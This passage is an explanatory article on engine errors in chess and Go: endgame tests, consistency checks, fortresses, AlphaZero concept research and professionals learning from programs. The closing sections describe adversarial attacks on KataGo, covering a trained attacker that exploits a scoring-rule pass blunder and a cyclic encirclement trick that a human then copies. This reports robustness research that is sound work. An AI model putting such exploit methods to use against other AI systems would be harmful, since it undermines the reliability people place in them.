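In total, the network alone made one mistake in about 430 positions, and with the search it made one in about 29,000. An early network from the same training run made a mistake in about one of every 120 positions, even with the same search.

Haque and colleagues found that the network made more errors on the less common types of position. Queen against rook, for example, is normally a win for the queen, and only 3.4 percent of the test positions were draws. In those draws the network alone chose a losing move 2 percent of the time, compared with a mistake rate of about 0.15 percent in the won positions.

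A club player could have corrected some of Leela's mistakes. In one example, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4. If both sides then race to promote, White promotes first, and the new queen either gives checkmate or wins Black's queen. Before any search, Leela's network rated the push slightly above the other moves. The search then switched to a king move that only draws. It still chose that move after 1,600 positions, and returned to the push for good at about 2,700.

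Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and to samples of five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32 percent of won positions and 1.07 percent of drawn ones. In endgames with a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87 percent of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where White was already attacking the pawn. Human players usually don't miss the chance to take it.

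But nobody uses Stockfish this way. In the four endgames where the researchers added a search of up to 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes. Stockfish can examine that many positions in about a microsecond on the best hardware. Professionals can also usually consult tablebases for such endings. The tests show that strong networks make mistakes that search mostly corrects. They don't give an error rate for middlegames, where there is no table of correct answers.

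### One position, two scores

A player can detect some engine errors without knowing the right answer. Swapping the colours of all the pieces and turning the board round gives the other side the same problem, so the score should not change. If the engine gives the two positions different scores, at least one must be wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea to Leela in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, again with a search of 400 positions. They also compared scores before and after a player's only legal move, and before and after the move Leela recommended. Scores ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of a point in expected score.

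| Comparison | Positions | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns, rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03 percent). In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, its estimate fell to zero, because the rook move allowed White to force checkmate. Increasing the amount of search eightfold reduced the number of failures by a factor of three to seven. Stockfish also failed some of the checks.

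These figures are out of date, since they describe a short search by a 2023 engine. Martin and colleagues ran a newer test on Stockfish 15 and 16, repeating an earlier study that had found many contradictions at depth 10, and they also found them at that depth. They then searched 21,000 positions from real Lichess games to depth 20 and compared each with its left-to-right mirror image. The two evaluations almost never differed by more than 0.30 pawns.

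Stockfish's evaluations are not entirely consistent. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 gave White a slight advantage of 0.66 at depth 20. With the colours swapped, it gave Black a decisive advantage of 2.17. The two scores converged beyond depth 25. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the researchers always found a depth after which the contradictions stopped.

The researchers traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, and because the lines Stockfish skips depend partly on what it has already searched, it skips different ones. When the researchers forced the same order on both positions, most of the differences vanished. They call this a natural property of the search, not a bug. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading the evaluation, since a slight edge and a decisive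 one cannot both be right. The example also supports the players who distrusted a depth of 18.

A consistency check cannot catch a mistake that an engine makes both times. If an engine wrongly scores a drawn position as a win, it will probably score the mirror image as a win too.

### A fortress that a person can prove is drawn

Chess players call a defensive set-up a fortress if the stronger side cannot break through, however many extra pieces it has. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a well-known example, which Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, used to test engines. White, to move, has only a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has:

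- a king on a6 and a queen on a5
- rooks on a4 and b5
- bishops on e5, f4 and g3
- pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5

By the usual piece values, Black is 29 points ahead, more than the value of three queens. But Black's queen and rooks cannot move because they are stuck behind their own pawns, which are all blocked. The black king cannot move either, because White's pawn on c6 guards its only free square. Black can move only the three bishops, which all travel on dark squares.

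White's four pawns stand on light squares, so Black's bishops can never attack them. If the white king also stays on light squares, the bishops can never give check or take away its next diagonal step, so White always has a safe king move. White can capture either rook with a pawn, but must not, because this would let Black's other pieces out. As long as White only moves the king, Black can never capture anything or advance a pawn, and the game ends in a draw under the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

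This argument covers every possible continuation, and a beginner can follow it. An engine searching 40 half-moves ahead finds only that Black still has an enormous material advantage. Zahavy and colleagues report that a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, identified the draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two.

They also gave engines two minutes for each of 53 positions of this general kind, including fortresses and close variants that are not drawn. Stockfish 8 evaluated about 30 percent correctly, Stockfish 15 about 42 percent, and Crystal, a program derived from Stockfish, 54 percent. People had chosen or composed these positions to fool computers, so the figures don't measure how often engines fail in ordinary games. The failures seem to come from a lack of training on such positions, because AlphaZero solved 96 percent after training on games that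 started from them.

Fortresses do occur in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer tournament game in which Leela, in a lost position, built one against Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated its own advantage at 7 pawns after examining 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above 3 for over a hundred moves, but the game was a draw. A Leela-style network that Monroe and Chalmers trained put the chance of a draw at 76 percent without any search, and strongly favored the only move that held the draw.

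Here the longer search failed and the engine with a different design succeeded, the reverse of what happened in the checkmate puzzles. Stockfish had been winning, but its error let Leela reach the fortress and draw.

These tests do not show whether Stockfish 19 still misjudges the Penrose position. The newest version Zahavy and colleagues used was Stockfish 15, and Monroe and Chalmers do not say which version played their game. Stockfish 19 may have learned something about fortresses from training on Leela's scores, but that is a guess. Anyone can test Stockfish 19 on the position with a home computer.

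### What can a person add to an engine?

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use engines. A player with good judgement could in principle do better than the engine alone, for instance by noticing a fortress or deciding which lines deserve a longer search.

Strong players doubt that human knowledge still adds much to an engine. In commentary on the 2024 World Championship that Anicker quotes, a former title challenger recalled feeling ten years earlier that a player with a laptop had nothing to fear from a supercomputer. The challenger was now unsure whether a human with a supercomputer would do any better than the supercomputer alone.

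Most top correspondence games end in draws, but draws would be common even if the human players added something to their engines' play, because a small improvement rarely turns a level position into a win. On Stockfish's own scale, raising an evaluation from 0.00 to +0.30 increases the chance of winning only from about 0.7 to 2.9 percent. A player who gained that much in every game would score about 0.514 on average, and it would take roughly 160 games to distinguish this from luck. The draws show that human judgement seldom decides a game between two people with good engines, but they don't rule out that it helps a little.

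### Are chess engines free of errors that people can see?

Yudkowsky's 2016 claim that humans could not spot the errors of chess engines was too strong if taken literally. Years later, a person could still prove that a position was drawn while Stockfish scored it as nearly won, and could catch Leela recommending a move that it rated as bad in its next evaluation. A player who knows that an engine overrates fortresses can even predict the direction of its error, so the engine is not epistemically efficient relative to that player by Arbital's definition.

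The claim holds up much better as advice. The tests found large errors in a tiny share of ordinary positions, and longer searches removed many of them. Keymer's remark that humans can no longer correct engines fairly describes nearly all opening preparation. In the exceptions, the person had firmer evidence against the evaluation than an impression, such as a blocked pawn chain, a tablebase or a second score for the same position. A grandmaster who only dislikes the engine's move in an open middlegame has no such evidence and is probably wrong.

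## Can professionals learn what the engines know?

Memorised engine moves help a player only until the opponent leaves the prepared line. A player who understood the ideas behind the moves could apply those ideas in unprepared positions. Many grandmasters hoped for this when they saw AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero had learned chess without human examples, but grandmasters could often describe the plans it followed. Researchers have since searched its network for human ideas and tried to teach grandmasters ideas that are absent from human games. Others have measured whether Go professionals play better than they did before AlphaGo.

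### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind reported AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72. An open letter on Stockfish's forum, quoted in Chess for All Ages (2018), called the result very impressive but objected to the match conditions.

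Each program had exactly one minute per move. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) explains that in most competitions, players get a fixed total for the whole game and divide it as they like. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, complained that the fixed minute made useless the developers' extensive work on getting Stockfish to recognise critical moments and spend more time on them. Pineta copied his statement to a Lichess forum in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. The version of Stockfish was also a year old and ran with far more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested.

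DeepMind answered these objections with a 1,000-game match, published in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in the main computer championship. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that it also beat Stockfish 9, then the newest version, and a Stockfish with a strong opening book.

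By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's 64 percent score in 2017 corresponds to an advantage of about 100 points, and its 57.5 percent score in 2018 to about 52. The critics were probably right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, although longer games between engines also tend to produce more draws. They were wrong if they thought Stockfish would have won a fair match. In *AlphaZero really is that good*, McGourty (2018) notes that the second match still left one doubt, because the programs ran on different kinds of hardware and nobody could give them exactly equal computing power.

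AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's time. It examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so in those games it examined only one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. AlphaZero must therefore have owed its strength to good judgement about which positions to examine and who stood better in them. This is the most interesting result for a human student, because a grandmaster might learn to judge a little more like AlphaZero but cannot learn to calculate like Stockfish.

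### Two pawns for two open files

AlphaZero often gave up pawns or pieces without getting anything back for many moves. A lesson by the Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge, a junior competition, includes an example. Playing Black, AlphaZero let White's bishop capture a pawn on the far side of the board and used the time to advance its own pawns towards White's king.

White's defences seemed to have no weak point. An attacker normally opens a path to the king by exchanging pawns, but White's pawns stood too far back for that. On move 15 AlphaZero, playing Black, pushed a pawn to g3, where White could take it. White took it with the f-pawn. AlphaZero then pushed another pawn to h4, White took that too, and AlphaZero recaptured with its queen.

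AlphaZero was now two pawns down. But it no longer had a pawn of its own on the g-file or the h-file, the two columns that led to White's king, so its queen and rooks could attack along both. White's extra pawns were no help against this attack. White soon gave back material to slow it, and the game ended in a draw.

A program that stops searching after a certain number of moves counts the lost pawns at once, but may not reach the point where the attack succeeds. It can only play such a sacrifice if its scoring function values open lines and active pieces highly enough. Silver and colleagues quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who thought that traditional engines "can drift" in positions that calculation cannot settle, and that AlphaZero was at its best in those positions.

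AlphaZero's use of its rook pawns also attracted attention. Players usually leave the h-file pawn on its starting square if their king may need its shelter, or push it when they are about to attack. The magazine New In Chess shows a game in which AlphaZero advanced this pawn three times in a row, to h6, after the players had exchanged queens and a quick checkmate was unlikely. From h6 the pawn attacked a black bishop whose only safe square was in the corner, and it took g7 away from Black's king. Pete notes that Leela also learned to cramp its opponents with lone advanced pawns.

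### What grandmasters took from the games

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so most players know it through the 210 games against Stockfish that the company published. Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, had access to thousands more. *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) is the fullest attempt to turn the games into lessons for people. Sadler compared the work to finding "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past".

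Grandmasters could describe much of AlphaZero's play in words they already had, because its style resembled Kasparov's. Keene's review *Game changer* (2019) reports the conclusion that AlphaZero, like Kasparov, attacks, sacrifices and seeks the initiative while keeping its own king safe. According to The Next Web (2018), Kasparov wrote in Science that he was pleased to see a style like his own.

Describing a sacrifice afterwards is much easier than knowing beforehand whether it will work. A lesson based on the book, Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge's *game changer pawn sacrifices and knight manoeuvres*, tells readers that they will never analyse as deeply as AlphaZero, and advises them to be more alert to slow knight manoeuvres and to chances to open lines with a pawn sacrifice. Players can use this advice to decide which moves to consider, but they still have to calculate whether a particular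 sacrifice is sound.

The famous games are also unrepresentative. Sadler chose the first 20 that DeepMind released, and McGourty reports that he counted seven pawn sacrifices in one of his favourites. In the whole match, 84 percent of games were drawn, so spectacular attacks decided far fewer games than the selection suggests.

Grandmasters now play this way. Lichess' *Shankland's AlphaZero Attack in the London System* describes a 2025 game in Prague in which the American grandmaster Sam Shankland had pushed his h-pawn deep into Ediz Gurel's position by move 10. The pawn made no immediate threat but could become dangerous if the position opened up. The label "AlphaZero attack" comes from the commentator, and Shankland may have found the plan in his own engine preparation. Showing that AlphaZero changed human chess would require counting such pawn advances in grandmaster games before and after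 2017, and checking whether players also make them in positions they have not prepared.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

Grandmasters explain AlphaZero's games with concepts such as king safety, but AlphaZero was never taught them and might choose its moves in an entirely different way. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Kramnik, tested whether its network contains anything that corresponds to these concepts.

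AlphaZero's network processes a position in about twenty layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, which the researchers call *z*. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of a concept in each, for example how much freedom of movement White's pieces have compared with Black's. Then they looked for fixed weights *w* and a constant *b* that made

w · z + b

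as close as possible to the concept's value. Such a formula is called a probe. If it also gives the right values in 30,000 other positions, the layer contains the concept in a form that is easy to read off.

The researchers took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten scoring function and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and stage of training. A probe might succeed just because a concept is obvious from the placement of the pieces, so they also tried probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights.

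Probes could easily read many concepts from AlphaZero's trained network that were hard to read before training. The probes' accuracy usually stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. AlphaZero had developed something close to human concepts from self-play alone.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from the concepts. Early in training, material was the best predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. When they used piece counts alone, the values they obtained for knights, rooks and queens settled close to those in beginners' books.

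Kramnik studied the same development without having seen these results. He went through games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training:

- After 16,000 steps it had a crude idea of what pieces are worth, and lost material in complicated exchanges. The copy from 32,000 steps understood material well and won all 100 of their games.
- By 64,000 steps it had become better at judging king safety when the two sides had different kinds of advantage. The 32,000-step copy underrated its attacks and overrated its own.
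- By 128,000 steps it could tell much better which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended accurately and won with the extra material.

Kramnik's analysis and the probes showed the same order, with material first and king safety later. This agreement is good evidence that an expert can see real differences in how a program plays, at least when he compares a weaker version with a stronger one. However, almost nine-tenths of the training still remained after 128,000 steps.

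A probe also cannot show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves, because a number in the network may rise and fall with king safety without affecting the choice. Some of the program's concepts also match human ones less well as it gets stronger. Its assessment of threats first came to resemble Stockfish 8's and later moved away from it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline across the layers of another network of grandmaster strength. Probes found concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or may just store familiar ones in a form that simple probes cannot read.

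### A preference that was an accident

McGrath and colleagues also found a risk in learning from a single engine. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black's two main third moves are the Berlin Defence, which is a knight move, and a pawn move to a6. Many grandmasters consider them equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and recorded the probability each network gave to each of the two moves before any search.

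| Training run | Berlin Defence | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly preferred one move, but the networks disagreed on which. In 2018 McGourty noticed that the Berlin Defence was the most common position in AlphaZero's training games. He joked that Kramnik, who made the opening famous when he used it against Kasparov in 2000, had stumbled on "the Holy Grail of chess". With a different random start, AlphaZero might just as well have seemed to reject the Berlin. A professional who wants to learn about chess from an engine's preference should first check whether a second, separately trained engine shares it.

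### Looking for ideas that human games lack

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that nobody had. By a concept they meant a direction in the space of a layer's numbers, in other words a list of weights *v* such that v · z is high when the concept is present. They proceeded as follows:

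1. They picked positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one had not.
2. From AlphaZero's search they took the continuation it liked best and some that it had rejected. They looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a value as the rejected ones after every move, or at least as low a value if the plan was to prevent something. Among all such lists they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which usually sets most of the weights to zero.
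3. They tested whether the concept could be taught to another program. The pupil was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. Pupils that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.
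4. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each list of weights from patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 percent of those left.

Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 survived. The researchers turned these into puzzles, positions in which AlphaZero's best plan follows the concept.

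"Novel" here means only that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero than of grandmasters, so some grandmaster may already have thought of it. The test compares human games with AlphaZero's games, but it represents both using AlphaZero's network. The researchers say that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

In one puzzle, for example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, then retreated it to e3 after Black attacked it with a pawn move to h6. The resulting position was the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn was on h6, which looks like a free move for Black.

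The gift harms Black. In AlphaZero's main line, Black attacks White's queen a few moves later, and White gives it up for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. But the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king less sheltered, so White comes out with the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster had not thought of using the first to prepare the second.

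### Four grandmasters take the test

The pupils were four of the world's leading grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They first solved one set without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts, so the grandmasters had to work out each one from the moves.

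| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they got 13 of 52 positions right (25 percent) in the first set and 24 of 51 (47 percent) in the second. The second set contained new positions, so they could not have improved by memorising the answers.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But by the usual formula, eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average imply a standard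 error of at least 0.3, so luck is still unlikely but not negligible.

The study also had no control group. The researchers could have had some grandmasters solve both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers, or study random AlphaZero positions in between. They made the second comparison for their computer pupils but not for the human ones. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just learned to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the latter possibility, but think top players are less prone to it than others because they look for unobvious moves anyway. That is reasonable, but a grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange solutions knows that the natural move is probably wrong, which is a warning players don't get in a real game.

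An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who found a different move that was just as good got no credit, so a grandmaster could score higher by guessing which of two equally good moves AlphaZero would play. Even after the lesson, the four grandmasters chose a different move from AlphaZero in more than half of the puzzles.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. One grandmaster missed the idea in another puzzle when solving it alone. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the same grandmaster explained in ordinary chess terms that a quiet queen move prevented an enemy knight from advancing, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn push that was "not natural".

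### Professional Go after 2016

The evidence from Go is much larger in scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo to score each one. If KataGo gave its own choice a 55 percent chance of winning and the professional's move 52 percent, the professional's move lost 3 points and scored 97 out of 100.

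Professionals hardly improved by this measure between 1950 and 2016. Their scores rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became available. The comparison accounts for differences between individual players, so better players replacing weaker ones cannot fully explain the rise.

The researchers also measured originality by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their collection. As the collection grows, this move should come later, because players have already tried more openings. But after 2016, it suddenly began to come earlier.

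New moves were risky before the strong programs arrived. The figures below show the quality of moves relative to ordinary moves from that earlier period, in percentage points of winning chance.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Players used to lose about 0.6 points when they left known paths, and afterwards they lost only about 0.1. An improvement of 0.6 points per move also adds up to about 18 points of winning chance over the 30 moves that each player makes in the first 60, if the opponent has not improved.

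KataGo is not an independent measure of this change, because professionals have studied with it and similar programs. If they had picked up one of its mistakes, they would appear to have improved. But these programs beat the best humans so easily that most of the moves KataGo prefers must really be better. The change also came so suddenly, after such a long period of little progress, that it is hard to think of a cause other than studying with these programs.

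### Did they memorise better moves or understand them?

Professionals could have achieved some of this improvement by memorizing engine moves, as chess players do with openings. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

The roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, which they should not have done if professionals had only copied the engine. Moves 21 to 50 improved too. By move 21, 99 percent of games had diverged from every earlier game in the collection, so players in those games could not have memorised the right answer to the whole-board position. Professionals also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would not help.

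To check the rise in originality, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, as if they had been played just before 2016. Any human move copied from those games would then not count as new. The result hardly changed.

These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which players reproduce whole openings, but they are less conclusive about copying on a smaller scale. Go players learn many standard corner sequences, such as the early 3-3 invasion that AlphaGo made popular. A position at move 30 can be new as a whole while every corner contains a sequence that both players know by heart. A move that isn't KataGo's first choice may also have been memorised from a program, since it could be KataGo's second choice or the first choice of a different program.

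Still, a memorised corner sequence is only good if it suits the rest of the board, and the professionals chose better in positions where nobody could have told them which one to use. At the least, they acquired better judgement. The game records don't show whether they could explain it. Players had long relied on intuitions trained on human games, and they may now have intuitions trained on machine games that are just as hard to put into words.

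The study also covers only the first 60 moves, because earlier work found that players learned from the programs mainly in this phase. A professional game often lasts three times as long. Professionals seem to have gained much less in the later fighting, where the outcome depends more on exact calculation.

In both chess and Go, experts did better in positions they had not seen before, so memorised answers cannot explain the improvement. The Go study has a larger sample, but only the chess experiment recorded what the players were shown and what they said about it. Neither study tested whether experts can tell a program's good strange moves from its bad ones.

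### Lee Sedol on the players who came after him

Lee Sedol retired in 2019. He described himself as the first person to lose his job to AI in an August 2026 interview with 연 (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*. He had wanted to advance the game and guide other players. Once he had to follow a program and try to understand it, he could no longer do that, and being a professional lost its meaning for him. He had learned Go as an art with no correct answers, but players now study from what he called an answer sheet.

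Nine days later, at a public discussion in Seoul, he was more hopeful about today's professionals. He said that understanding just three out of ten of a program's moves is enough to make someone a top player, as 장 (2026) reported in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*. The figure is rough, not measured, but it fits the other evidence that the leading players understand more than their rivals and still don't understand most of what the program does.

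Shin Jin-seo is widely regarded as the best player today. Lee called the gap between himself and Shin the difference between heaven and earth, and said he would need extra stones at the start to play him. He put this down to the enormous progress of AI. Some of the gap must have other causes, since Lee has not competed for seven years. But he also said that players used to rest or look through old games the day before a match, and now practise against programs until shortly before it begins.

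He also said that after several years of study, professionals understand the programs so much better that they have begun to play a human kind of Go again. Shin and colleagues' figures, which end in 2021, give this some support. After 2016, players departed from known sequences of moves earlier, even in games where their first new move was not the one KataGo would have chosen.

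## How were blind spots found in superhuman Go programs, and have they been closed?

Professionals who study with KataGo assume, with good reason in ordinary positions, that its judgements are nearly always right. In 2022 researchers trained another program to look for positions that KataGo misjudges. That program beat KataGo in almost every game but lost to beginners, and a strong amateur then learned its method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo's developer has since retrained the engine on such positions, but a newly trained attacker could still beat a version from May 2024 in most games.

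### Weaknesses known before 2022

Go players already knew that strong engines misread ladders, one of the first tactics a beginner learns. In a ladder, one player chases a group that has only one way to run, and the chaser has only one way to keep up. The same shape repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. If the group reaches a friendly stone, it escapes and the chaser's position usually collapses. If it reaches the edge or enemy stones, it dies. A beginner can tell which will happen by tracing the diagonal, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that engines still misjudged ladders after thousands of search visits.

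David Wu, KataGo's developer, worked around the ladder problem with ordinary code that reads ladders and passes the answer to the network. Similar code counts liberties, the empty points next to a group, because engines occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured. Wu also added a large collection of variations of the Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated corner opening, to KataGo's training.

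Wang and colleagues also show a composed position that a beginner can win as Black. To capture a large white group, Black has to connect several separate groups. If White plays between two of them, Black connects those two. Otherwise, Black connects any other pair. One mistake loses the game, and when KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black in 40 percent of games. The position is very unlikely to arise in a real game, so it did not give people a way to beat KataGo from an empty board.

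### Training a player to beat one opponent

An adversarial policy is a player that learns only to beat one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues trained theirs against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, which stayed frozen and so could not learn from its defeats. The attacker could give that network any position and receive its move probabilities and evaluation, but could not see the numbers inside it. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this kind of access.

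In self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves, and its search assumes that the opponent would choose moves as it does. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. On the opponent's turns, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's move. The network made these predictions without any search of its own, since simulating KataGo's full search at every step would have taken far too much computation.

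The attacker began with random moves, which would almost never beat a strong engine, so the researchers first set it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger version. Towards the end they also let KataGo search longer, up to 131,072 visits per move.

### A win on a scoring rule

The researchers' first successful attacker was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search. The attacker secured one corner and left weak stones scattered over the rest of the board. Human players would agree after the game that those stones were dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules used in the match, which are designed for computer play, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the areas around them. KataGo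 passed as though it had already won, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247 this way. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86.

KataGo's pass was a blunder by the goal it was trained on, though some people thought it was only passing as a polite human would. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the rules they used, and that they had switched off its options for human-style scoring. The blunder was shallow, and the attack stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

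### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place. They estimated that this took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later put the figure at about 10 percent in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Unless the ring breaks out, makes two eyes or captures some of the surrounding stones, the attacker can fill the ring's liberties and capture it. The ring is large, so losing it usually decides the game.

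A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black. KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90 percent before move 10. White started the small inside group on move 20 and began closing in from outside on move 74. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might have found. In such games KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses one move before the capture.

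The attacker used 600 visits per move in these tests against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that this version of KataGo is stronger than any human from about 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The difference between 82 and 72 percent could be due to chance, since each of those settings was tested in only 50 games, but the fall from 97.3 percent could not. Longer searches therefore help, but the benefit grows slowly.

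Search probably helps so little because the network makes the same mistake in every position along a line, so the search reveals the danger only when it reaches the capture. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker also learned to set its traps further ahead. The capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance against shorter searches, and 8.4 moves after it against searches of 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

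The attacker plays badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

By the Elo formula, a player who scores 97.3 percent against an opponent is about 620 points stronger. The formula assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. That assumption fails here, because the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats every professional, yet most amateurs beat the attacker.

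A stronger program does not always resist the attack better. Partway through training, the attacker used a cruder version of the trick. It worked well against the strongest KataGo network but less and less well against an early, weak one. The weak network probably did not recognise the danger either, but it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its group.

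### A human wins without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap by hand. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek describes Pelrine as a strong US amateur. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program run by other people that was then the strongest available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to any opponent. Pelrine then beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another free Go engine, while each searched 100,000 positions per move.

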